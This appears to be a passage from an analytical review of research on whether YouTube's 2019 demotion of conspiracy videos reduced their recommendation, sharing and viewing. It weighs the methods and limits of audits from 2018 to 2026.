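Marc Faddoul and Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, carried out their study with Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer. They began with 250 of the most subscribed English-language channels, took the latest video from each and collected 20 watch-next recommendations for it. They added the channel recommended most often to their list, then repeated the process until they had 12,000 channels. Software sorted these into groups, and the researchers kept the news and information group, which included the BBC, CNN and Fox News. They added 43 channels by hand, for a total of 1,146.

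Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their program opened the latest video from each channel and recorded the first 20 recommendations. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, and in all they analysed more than 8 million recommendations. The program connected from the United States without logging in and with no viewing history.

People could not have watched all these videos, so the researchers trained a classifier on 542 conspiracy videos and 568 others. They chose conspiracy videos whose main argument broadly fitted four criteria: it explained events as secret plots by powerful forces, went against scientific consensus, relied on supposedly privileged information instead of evidence, and could not be disproved. The classifier reads a video's title, description, tags and transcript, along with up to 200 comments, in which "they" was one of the most predictive words.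 The text and tone of the comments carry 64% of the weight, so the score depends more on the comments than on the video itself.

The researchers tested the classifier on 340 videos they had labelled by hand. Its precision was 78%, meaning that 78% of the videos it flagged as conspiratorial were conspiratorial. Its recall was 86%, meaning that it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos. The test videos were spread evenly across the range of scores, unlike real recommendations, so these rates may not hold for the full collection.

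To allow for false alarms, the researchers weighted each recommendation of a flagged video by the video's probability of being conspiratorial, so ten recommendations of a video that scored 0.7 counted as seven. They ignored videos that scored below 0.5 and made no correction for those the classifier missed, so they consider their totals conservative.

### The fall and the rebound

At the end of 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were conspiratorial. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019, more than two months after the announcement. At the start of June it briefly reached 3%, about 70% below its peak, and then rose again.

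A second measure gives more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, because more people see them. By this measure, the videos' share of recommendations peaked at about 6%, reached its low in May 2019 and then climbed steadily. By the end of the study it was only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement.

The simple share of recommendations that are conspiratorial can fall while the share weighted by views rises. In an invented example, a large channel's video has 900,000 views, a small channel's has 100,000, and each carries 20 recommendations. At first, one of the large channel's recommendations and five of the small channel's are conspiratorial. The simple share is 6 out of 40, or 15%, and the weighted share is 7%. Later, the large channel has two conspiratorial recommendations and the small channel has one. The simple share has halved to 7.5%, but the weighted share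 has risen to 9.5%.

MIT Technology Review reported that recommendations of these videos had fallen by about 70% by May 2019 and then risen to 40% below the starting level, but it combined figures from two different measures. The 70% matches the simple count and the 40% comes from the weighted one, so the difference between them doesn't measure the rebound.

Faddoul and colleagues call YouTube's claims of 50% and 70% "mostly consistent" with their own results. That is fair for the direction and rough size of the fall, but YouTube measured its 70% in September and October, months after the researchers' count had started rising again from its low. Both results can be right because YouTube measured watch time across the whole site, while the researchers counted what a logged-out visitor would be offered on news and information channels. The weighted measure is closer to what people saw, and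 it suggests a smaller lasting effect on those channels.

### Which channels lost and which gained

Much of the change came from a few channels. Before April 2019, ten channels, including X22Report, Edge of Wonder and David Icke's, accounted for more than 20% of all conspiratorial recommendations. Afterwards they accounted for less than 0.5%. The share from five others (Fox News, Science Channel, London Real, The Nimitz Encounters and After Skool) rose from under 0.5% to 25%.

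The fall from a fifth to almost nothing is too large to be explained by how the researchers picked the channels. Some movement of this kind is inevitable when they pick the channels that led the list before a date and those that led it after. The researchers concluded that YouTube mostly selected by channel. They also suspected that most of the five rising channels, which mix ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones, were on some kind of approved list.

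YouTube has confirmed part of this for Fox News, which it named in December 2019 as one of the authoritative sources it favours. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Fox News Got a Big Boost on YouTube From an Algorithm Change* reported that the channel's monthly views more than doubled in a year, to 245 million in June 2020. YouTube replied that CNN, NBC News and MSNBC had grown faster in percentage terms, and Fox credited a new YouTube team. David Pakman, a left-leaning YouTube commentator, supported action against conspiracy theories but called himself "collateral damage", estimating that he had lost 5.5 million views a month as recommendations shifted to large media companies.

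The Science Channel case is less clear. A programme about the pyramids can attract comments from people who believe aliens built them, and a classifier that relies so heavily on comments may label the programme conspiratorial. Some of the 25% could be such errors.

Faddoul and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the rebound:

- video makers had worked out how to avoid demotion;
- YouTube was replacing manual moderation with software;
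- YouTube had relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained.

The last explanation would matter most for the claim that YouTube turned away from engagement, but the researchers had no evidence favouring any of the three. Their channel figures suggest a simpler cause. If YouTube boosts a channel as a trusted source, it may recommend the channel's conspiratorial videos more often along with its news reports. This could happen without anyone evading the policy or YouTube relaxing it.

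### The topics that stayed

The researchers found relatively few recommendations for videos promoting flat-earth claims, miracle cures or false accounts of 9/11, the three kinds YouTube had named in January. Theories about the Kennedy assassination and Sandy Hook were also rarely recommended, and YouTube had effectively filtered out claims that vaccines cause autism. Early in the coronavirus outbreak, the researchers found no recommendations for conspiracy videos about the virus, although the site had many.

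Other subjects remained common. The largest group covered alternative science and history, including claims that ancient technology had been lost, that the American government was secretly in contact with aliens, and that climate change is a hoax. Another group treated disasters and elections as fulfilled prophecies or described world leaders as reptiles. Political conspiracies such as QAnon made up 26% of the conspiratorial videos but only 13% of the recommendations, so on average YouTube recommended them half as often as conspiratorial videos overall.

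Faddoul and colleagues conclude that what YouTube demotes is "a question of policy more than technology". They point out that the FBI had linked QAnon and similar theories to a risk of violence, which makes it hard to argue that YouTube had started with the most dangerous material. The coronavirus result shows that YouTube could keep one subject almost free of rumours, but not that it could do so for every subject. A new virus has a distinctive name, and YouTube could promote health agencies in place of the rumours. The researchers give no earlier figures for flat-earth or 9/11 videos on these channels, so they can't show how much of those videos' scarcity was due to the policy.

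An audit from the following weeks was less favourable to YouTube. In *What's "Up Next"?*, Matamoros‐Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021) searched daily for "coronavirus", "feminism" and "beauty" from 7 March to 22 April 2020 and followed the top five recommendations from each result through three steps. They found that YouTube was boosting established media, as it had said, but still recommended misleading and controversial videos.

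### People who already watch conspiracy videos

Faddoul and colleagues also measured a filter bubble, in which more conspiratorial videos tended to lead to more conspiratorial recommendations. This effect was strongest between October 2018 and January 2019, then weakened roughly in line with the overall fall in such recommendations. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a conspiratorial recommendation drops from 40% to 20% after a conspiracy video and from 4% to 2% after other videos. Everyone sees fewer of them, but someone watching a conspiracy video is still ten times as likely as other viewers to be recommended one.

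The study probably understates how often YouTube recommended such videos to their regular viewers, because its program had no viewing history and YouTube tailors recommendations to what each person has watched. *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* describes an experiment in which users first watched conspiracy videos. Their share of conspiratorial recommendations rose quickly and was hard to reverse by switching to other videos. The experiment compares viewers with different histories, so it can't show whether regular viewers were recommended less of this material than before 2019.

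The study's lack of viewing histories makes its exact percentages more doubtful than its trend, because the researchers used the same method throughout. But recommendations for people with a viewing history may have changed at a different pace, and only YouTube has the data to check this.

The classifier sometimes mistook debunking videos for conspiratorial ones, and the researchers applied the same correction for these false alarms to the whole period. If YouTube recommended more news reports about QAnon as it boosted established media, the share of false alarms may have risen, and part of the rebound would then be measurement error.

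Videos about ancient aliens or biblical prophecy may meet the researchers' criteria for conspiracy videos without being harmful misinformation under YouTube's policy, so YouTube did not necessarily break its promise each time it continued to recommend one.

Chaslot's involvement in the study is a reason for caution, because he had campaigned against the recommender for years and helped decide what counted as a conspiracy. But the team published its training examples, its list of channels and the videos it flagged, so others could check the labels. The results also supported much of what YouTube had claimed. Nicas (2020), in *Can YouTube Quiet Its Conspiracy Theorists?*, described them in the New York Times as real but uneven progress.

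### The sudden drop in February 2019

Researchers at Queensland University of Technology reported that the rate of recommendations of "alternative influence" channels fell much more abruptly, from 7.8% in early February 2019 to 0.4% after 15 February, a drop of about 95%. The label comes from a 2018 report by Becca Lewis and covers a network of political commentators who range from libertarians to white nationalists.

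The fall came three weeks after the announcement, so the new policy is an obvious possible explanation. A sudden fall would also fit a decision about whole channels, like the one that seems to have removed X22Report and the others. But YouTube had said it would start with a very small set of videos, and its examples were medical and historical falsehoods, while much of what these commentators publish is political opinion. Faddoul and colleagues also saw no steady decline in conspiratorial recommendations until April.

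YouTube was also constantly changing its recommender. In the January announcement, YouTube (2019) mentioned "hundreds of changes" over the previous year, and it had restricted recommendations of supremacist videos since 2017. The drop shows that YouTube could almost stop recommending a group of channels within days, but the only evidence linking the drop to the borderline policy is its timing.

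## Did people see and share less of this material?

People may keep watching and sharing a video that YouTube recommends less, because they can find it in other ways. Outsiders can check sharing more easily than viewing, because anyone can see links on public sites. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) counted links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit from 1 October 2018 to 31 May 2019, about four months on each side of the announcement. The researchers used a public sample of about 1% of tweets and 79 million Reddit posts, which together contained about 8 million links to YouTube.

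YouTube doesn't disclose which videos it demotes, so the researchers chose three groups it had probably affected and one for comparison:

- 6,752 conspiracy videos, which Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid's classifier had flagged;
- about 86,000 videos on any subject from 80 "conspiracy channels", each of which had posted at least 15 of those conspiracy videos;
- about 41,000 videos from 69 "alternative influence" channels, the network of political commentators whose recommendations had dropped suddenly in February 2019;
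- about 790,000 videos from 65 mainstream news outlets, as the comparison.

### Measuring the change in sharing

The researchers used interrupted time series analysis, which suits a change that reaches everyone at once. It projects the earlier trend forward and tests whether later figures depart from it, either in a sudden shift or in a change of slope. For example, if a group of videos had been getting a steady 100 links a day before the announcement, an immediate drop to 80 a day would be a sudden shift, and a gradual decline to 99, then 98, would be a change of slope.

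They fitted this equation to each group on each site:

ln(G + 1) = β₁ ln(V + 1) + β₂ ln(G′ + 1) + β₃T + β₄d

- G is the number of links to the group's videos on a given day. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined on days with no links.
- V is the number of links to all YouTube videos that day, so β₁ allows for busy and quiet days.
- G′ is the group's number of links the day before. A video that many people share on Monday usually still gets some links on Tuesday, and β₂ measures this carry-over.
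- T is 0 before 25 January 2019 and 1 from then on, so β₃ measures a jump.
- d is the number of days since the announcement, and 0 before it, so β₄ measures a change of slope.

The equation includes V partly because on 1 February YouTube removed a feature that automatically tweeted creators' new uploads. YouTube links of every kind then became rarer on Twitter for a reason unrelated to demotion.

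Because the equation uses logarithms, a small coefficient is roughly a percentage change. These are the results, where "none" means no statistically significant change:

| Group | Slope on Twitter, per day | Slope on Reddit, per day | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | −0.79% | −0.59% | none |
| Alternative influence channels | −0.36% | −0.33% | none |
| Conspiracy channels | none | none | +16% on Reddit |
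| Mainstream news | +0.23% | +0.12% | +10% on Reddit |

Sharing of conspiracy videos therefore fell by about 0.7% a day across the two sites, and sharing of alternative influence videos by about 0.3%. For conspiracy videos on Twitter, β₄ is −0.0079. Compounded over the 126 days from the announcement to 31 May, in the model, that leaves links on that day at about 37% of what they would otherwise have been (exp(−0.0079 × 126) ≈ 0.37), if the other terms are held fixed. One of those terms is the previous day's links, which had also been falling. If they follow the same trend, the figure drops to about 19%.

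The drop is smaller when measured by simple averages. Conspiracy videos' average share of all YouTube links fell by 21% on Twitter and 41% on Reddit between the two periods. The later period's averages include its first weeks, when little had changed.

### Was demotion the cause?

The timing fits demotion well for the conspiracy videos, because links to them fell clearly in April, when recommendations of such videos were also falling. It fits badly for the alternative influence channels. Links to their videos did not drop until mid-May, three months after recommendations of them had. The researchers had compiled their list of these channels' videos by July 2019. If they compiled it in May, it lacks later uploads, and part of the drop in links is due to those missing videos.

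The equation also has no term for a group's trend before the announcement. If people were already sharing a group of videos less and less in December, β₄ could include the rest of that decline. This is a real possibility for the conspiracy videos. Recommendations of them peaked at the end of 2018, so many of the videos probably date from around then, and people share most videos less over time.

Buntain and colleagues argue that the true fall was probably larger than the one they measured, because any videos they included that YouTube had not demoted would dilute the effect. That holds for random errors but not for ageing, because people share videos less as they get older, whether or not YouTube has demoted them. The mainstream outlets are also an imperfect comparison, because YouTube was promoting such channels at the time. The rise in sharing of their videos suggests that people had not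 lost interest in YouTube news altogether, but it doesn't show how much people would have shared if the recommender had not changed.

Shares are also an imperfect measure of views, because a few enthusiasts can post a link hundreds of times to people who never click on it, and many people watch videos without sharing them. The study did not include Facebook, where people may have shared the videos in private groups that researchers couldn't see.

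### What filled the gap?

The rise for conspiracy channels on Reddit is the study's most awkward result for YouTube. One of two explanations Buntain and colleagues offer is that creators may have adapted by deleting videos that YouTube might penalise and making milder ones. Some evidence supports this. When the researchers collected these channels' uploads, 372 flagged videos that should have been there were missing, and many of those they checked had been deleted or made private.

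The second explanation is displacement. When YouTube stops recommending a video, it recommends another in its place, and for a conspiracy enthusiast the next-best match may come from the same channel. A viewer who would have seen a video claiming that the 9/11 attacks were staged might instead see one about lost ancient technology. YouTube could then report a fall in borderline viewing even though the channel kept its audience.

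Neither explanation accounts for the lack of a significant rise on Twitter. The study also included only the 80 channels that were still active when the researchers collected their videos. It left out channels that YouTube had deleted or whose owners had given up, so the 80 may have been doing better than average. In plain averages, the channels' share of YouTube links on Reddit rose by only 5%, compared with 19% for mainstream news. Displacement is plausible, but this study provides only weak evidence for it.

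### What bots met in 2021

Later studies looked at what YouTube showed people. In March 2021, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues used bots (programs that operate the site as a person would) to imitate someone who takes up a conspiracy theory and then drops it (*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, 2021). Each bot logged in and watched 40 videos promoting one theory, then 40 debunking it. The researchers ran ten bots on each of five subjects: 9/11, the moon landing, chemtrails (the belief that aircraft spray harmful chemicals), the flat earth and vaccines. They judged by hand 2,914 of the videos YouTube offered.

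The results varied by subject. At the start, 14% of the top ten recommendations beside 9/11 conspiracy videos promoted the theory. The share rose to 43% after a bot watched 40 such videos, then fell to 13% after it watched 40 debunking videos. For vaccines, the share rose from 2% to 13%, then fell to zero. On the other three subjects, watching conspiracy videos did not significantly worsen the recommendations.

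Two years after YouTube named 9/11 videos among its examples of borderline content, it was still recommending them heavily to bot accounts that had watched many of them. The exception for subscribers can't explain this, because the bots did not subscribe to any channels. The flat-earth result is more favourable to YouTube.

Tomlein and colleagues also compared their results with a similar audit by Hussein, Juneja and Mitra from mid-2019. Tomlein's team had expected progress but found no overall improvement in recommendations. They were better for the moon landing but worse for vaccines, where videos promoting myths rose from 1% to 8% of the top six recommendations and debunking videos fell from 29% to 9%.

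But the earlier audit took place months after YouTube began demoting these videos, close to the low point that Faddoul and colleagues had measured. The comparison can show whether YouTube improved after mid-2019, but not what the original decision achieved. The supply of videos had also changed, most obviously on vaccines during the pandemic.

### What people watched in 2020

Researchers choose what bots watch, and few people watch 40 videos about 9/11 in a row. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used records of real browsing instead. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension log the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers looked for "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's and Steven Crowder's, and "extremist"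 ones, such as the white supremacist David Duke's.

Only 15% of participants watched any alternative video, and 6% watched any extremist one. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. The heaviest viewers had tended to show racial resentment and hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier.

To count "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead people to more extreme material, the researchers applied four conditions in turn:

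1. The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video (0.17% of all video visits).
2. The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching (0.07%).
3. They did not subscribe to the recommended channel (0.02%).
4. They did not subscribe to any other channel of that type (0.01%).

About 3% of participants had at least one visit that met all four conditions. Chen and colleagues call this a lower bound, partly because the extension did not cover phones. Even 3% of an audience of 100 million would be three million people.

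The study also suggests that demotion could have only a limited effect. People subscribed to the channel they were watching accounted for 61% of the views of alternative videos and 55% of those of extremist ones, and YouTube had exempted recommendations to subscribers from the start. About half the views of each type came directly after a visit to another site, and demotion doesn't affect those views either. However, YouTube would not have treated all these videos as borderline; Rogan's alone accounted for 22% of the time people spent on alternative videos.

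YouTube could still recommend videos about a false claim more often to people inclined to believe it. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues recruited 361 American YouTube users around the 2020 presidential election for *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (2022). Each participant logged in to their own account, started from a randomly assigned video and clicked through 20 recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the second. Because participants did not choose which recommendations to follow, differences in what YouTube offered them had to come from the data it already had on them.

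The participants least worried about fraudulent ballots got about four videos on election fraud among about 410 recommendations each, and the most worried got about 12. These counts include news reports and rebuttals. Videos refuting Donald Trump's claims outnumbered those endorsing them in every group, but the most worried participants got relatively more endorsements and fewer refutations.

YouTube did not begin removing false claims of election fraud until 8 December, when the study ended, so before then it could recommend such videos less but was not deleting them. Bisbee and colleagues found that some still reached receptive viewers. They did not account for which channels participants subscribed to, and some of the videos may have come from those channels, so the study can't establish that YouTube's filter failed. Participants were also mostly Democrats, so few firmly believed the fraud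 claims.

### Separating choice from recommendation

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of recommendations on what people watch from the effect of their own preferences. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them far-right viewers, and had four bots watch the first 60 videos of each history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations. One chose the top suggestion beside the video, another chose a random one from the same list, and the third chose a random one from the homepage.

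On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the person had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

This is good evidence that the recommender of early 2023, when the bots ran, did not push such viewers further than they were already going. Another bot study, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, found only a slight drift. On a scale from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right, the average for its most right-wing bots moved from 0.77 to 0.79 as they followed recommendations. But both studies measured political slant, which does not determine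 whether a video is accurate. YouTube's earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes that Hosseinmardi and colleagues count as the real viewers' own, since those viewers had probably used the site for years.

### The missing baseline

These studies don't establish whether the 2019 changes closed the rabbit holes. Chen and colleagues mention this as a possibility, but they can't test it with their data, because nobody recorded the recommendations that a comparable group of people received before 2019. Visits meeting all four of their conditions made up 0.01% of the total in 2020. If the share was also 0.01% in 2018, YouTube's changes made no difference. If it was 0.1%, it fell by nine-tenths.

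Researchers can't go back and collect the missing data either. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that a test would require rebuilding YouTube as it was before the changes, which as far as they know is impossible. YouTube presumably has old records of what it recommended and to whom, but its 70% figure doesn't measure how individual viewers' habits developed.

Earlier recommendations could make the later results look better. For example, a man who followed a recommendation to an extremist channel in 2017 and subscribed would count in 2020 as a subscriber watching what he had chosen, and he could no longer meet the conditions for a rabbit hole on that type of channel. The 2025 paper *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* likewise notes that the link between attitudes, subscriptions and viewing does not rule out a role for the recommender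 in people's first exposure.

The closest thing to a baseline is an earlier study by Hosseinmardi's group, which recorded what people watched from 2016 to 2019 but not what YouTube recommended. According to Chen and colleagues, that study and their own both found a small, concentrated audience, many of whom arrived from other sites. In the earlier study, 36–39% of visits to such videos came directly from another YouTube video, and the later results were broadly similar. This gives no sign that demotion greatly changed how people reached these channels. But the studies used different lists of channels, and flat-earth videos could have lost most of their audience even if viewing of political channels stayed much the same.

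### Audits from 2024 to 2026

More recent audits also lack a baseline from before 2019, but they can show whether YouTube still recommends misleading videos. *MYTHTRIAGE* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) covers eight myths about opioid addiction, including the claim that the drug kratom is a safe, non-addictive alternative to opioids. In December 2024 the researchers took 1,776 videos from YouTube searches, collected the top four recommendations for each, and repeated this for the recommended videos to a depth of five levels. They labelled the resulting 164,000 videos using language models they had checked against clinical experts.

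At the first level, 4.9% of recommended videos supported a myth and 16.4% opposed one. By the fifth level, these shares had fallen to 0.3% and 1.3%, mainly because the recommendations had shifted to other subjects. But among the recommendations beside myth-supporting videos, the share that led to another myth-supporting video rose from 12.7% at the first level to 22.2% at the fifth.

Search results, which the January policy didn't change, had about two videos supporting a myth for every three opposing one, while first-level recommendations had less than one for every three. Demotion would produce this kind of difference, but so could YouTube's promotion of authoritative sources. The search sample also included results sorted by date, views and ratings, where myths were more common. Some of the myths, such as the belief that addiction is self-imposed, may fall outside YouTube's definition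 of harmful misinformation. The recommendations were not personalised, so they don't show what a regular viewer of kratom videos would get.

People's activity elsewhere on the web may also affect their recommendations. Google can follow it through its tracking software on other companies' sites. For *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations* (2026), Chouaki, Nazir and Siby ran 100 logged-out bots that visited news articles and then returned to YouTube's homepage. They compared the text of the recommended videos with false claims identified by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The average score rose by 0.0134 after the visits in Chrome, which allowed the tracking, but there was no such rise in Brave, a browser that blocks it.

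These results, published in March 2026, are preliminary, and the effect is small. If the effect holds up, audits that control only what a bot watches on YouTube miss part of what shapes a real person's recommendations. But it is weak evidence about demotion, because a video debunking a false claim uses much the same words as one promoting it. Some or even all of the extra similarity could come from fact-checks, which YouTube has no reason to demote.
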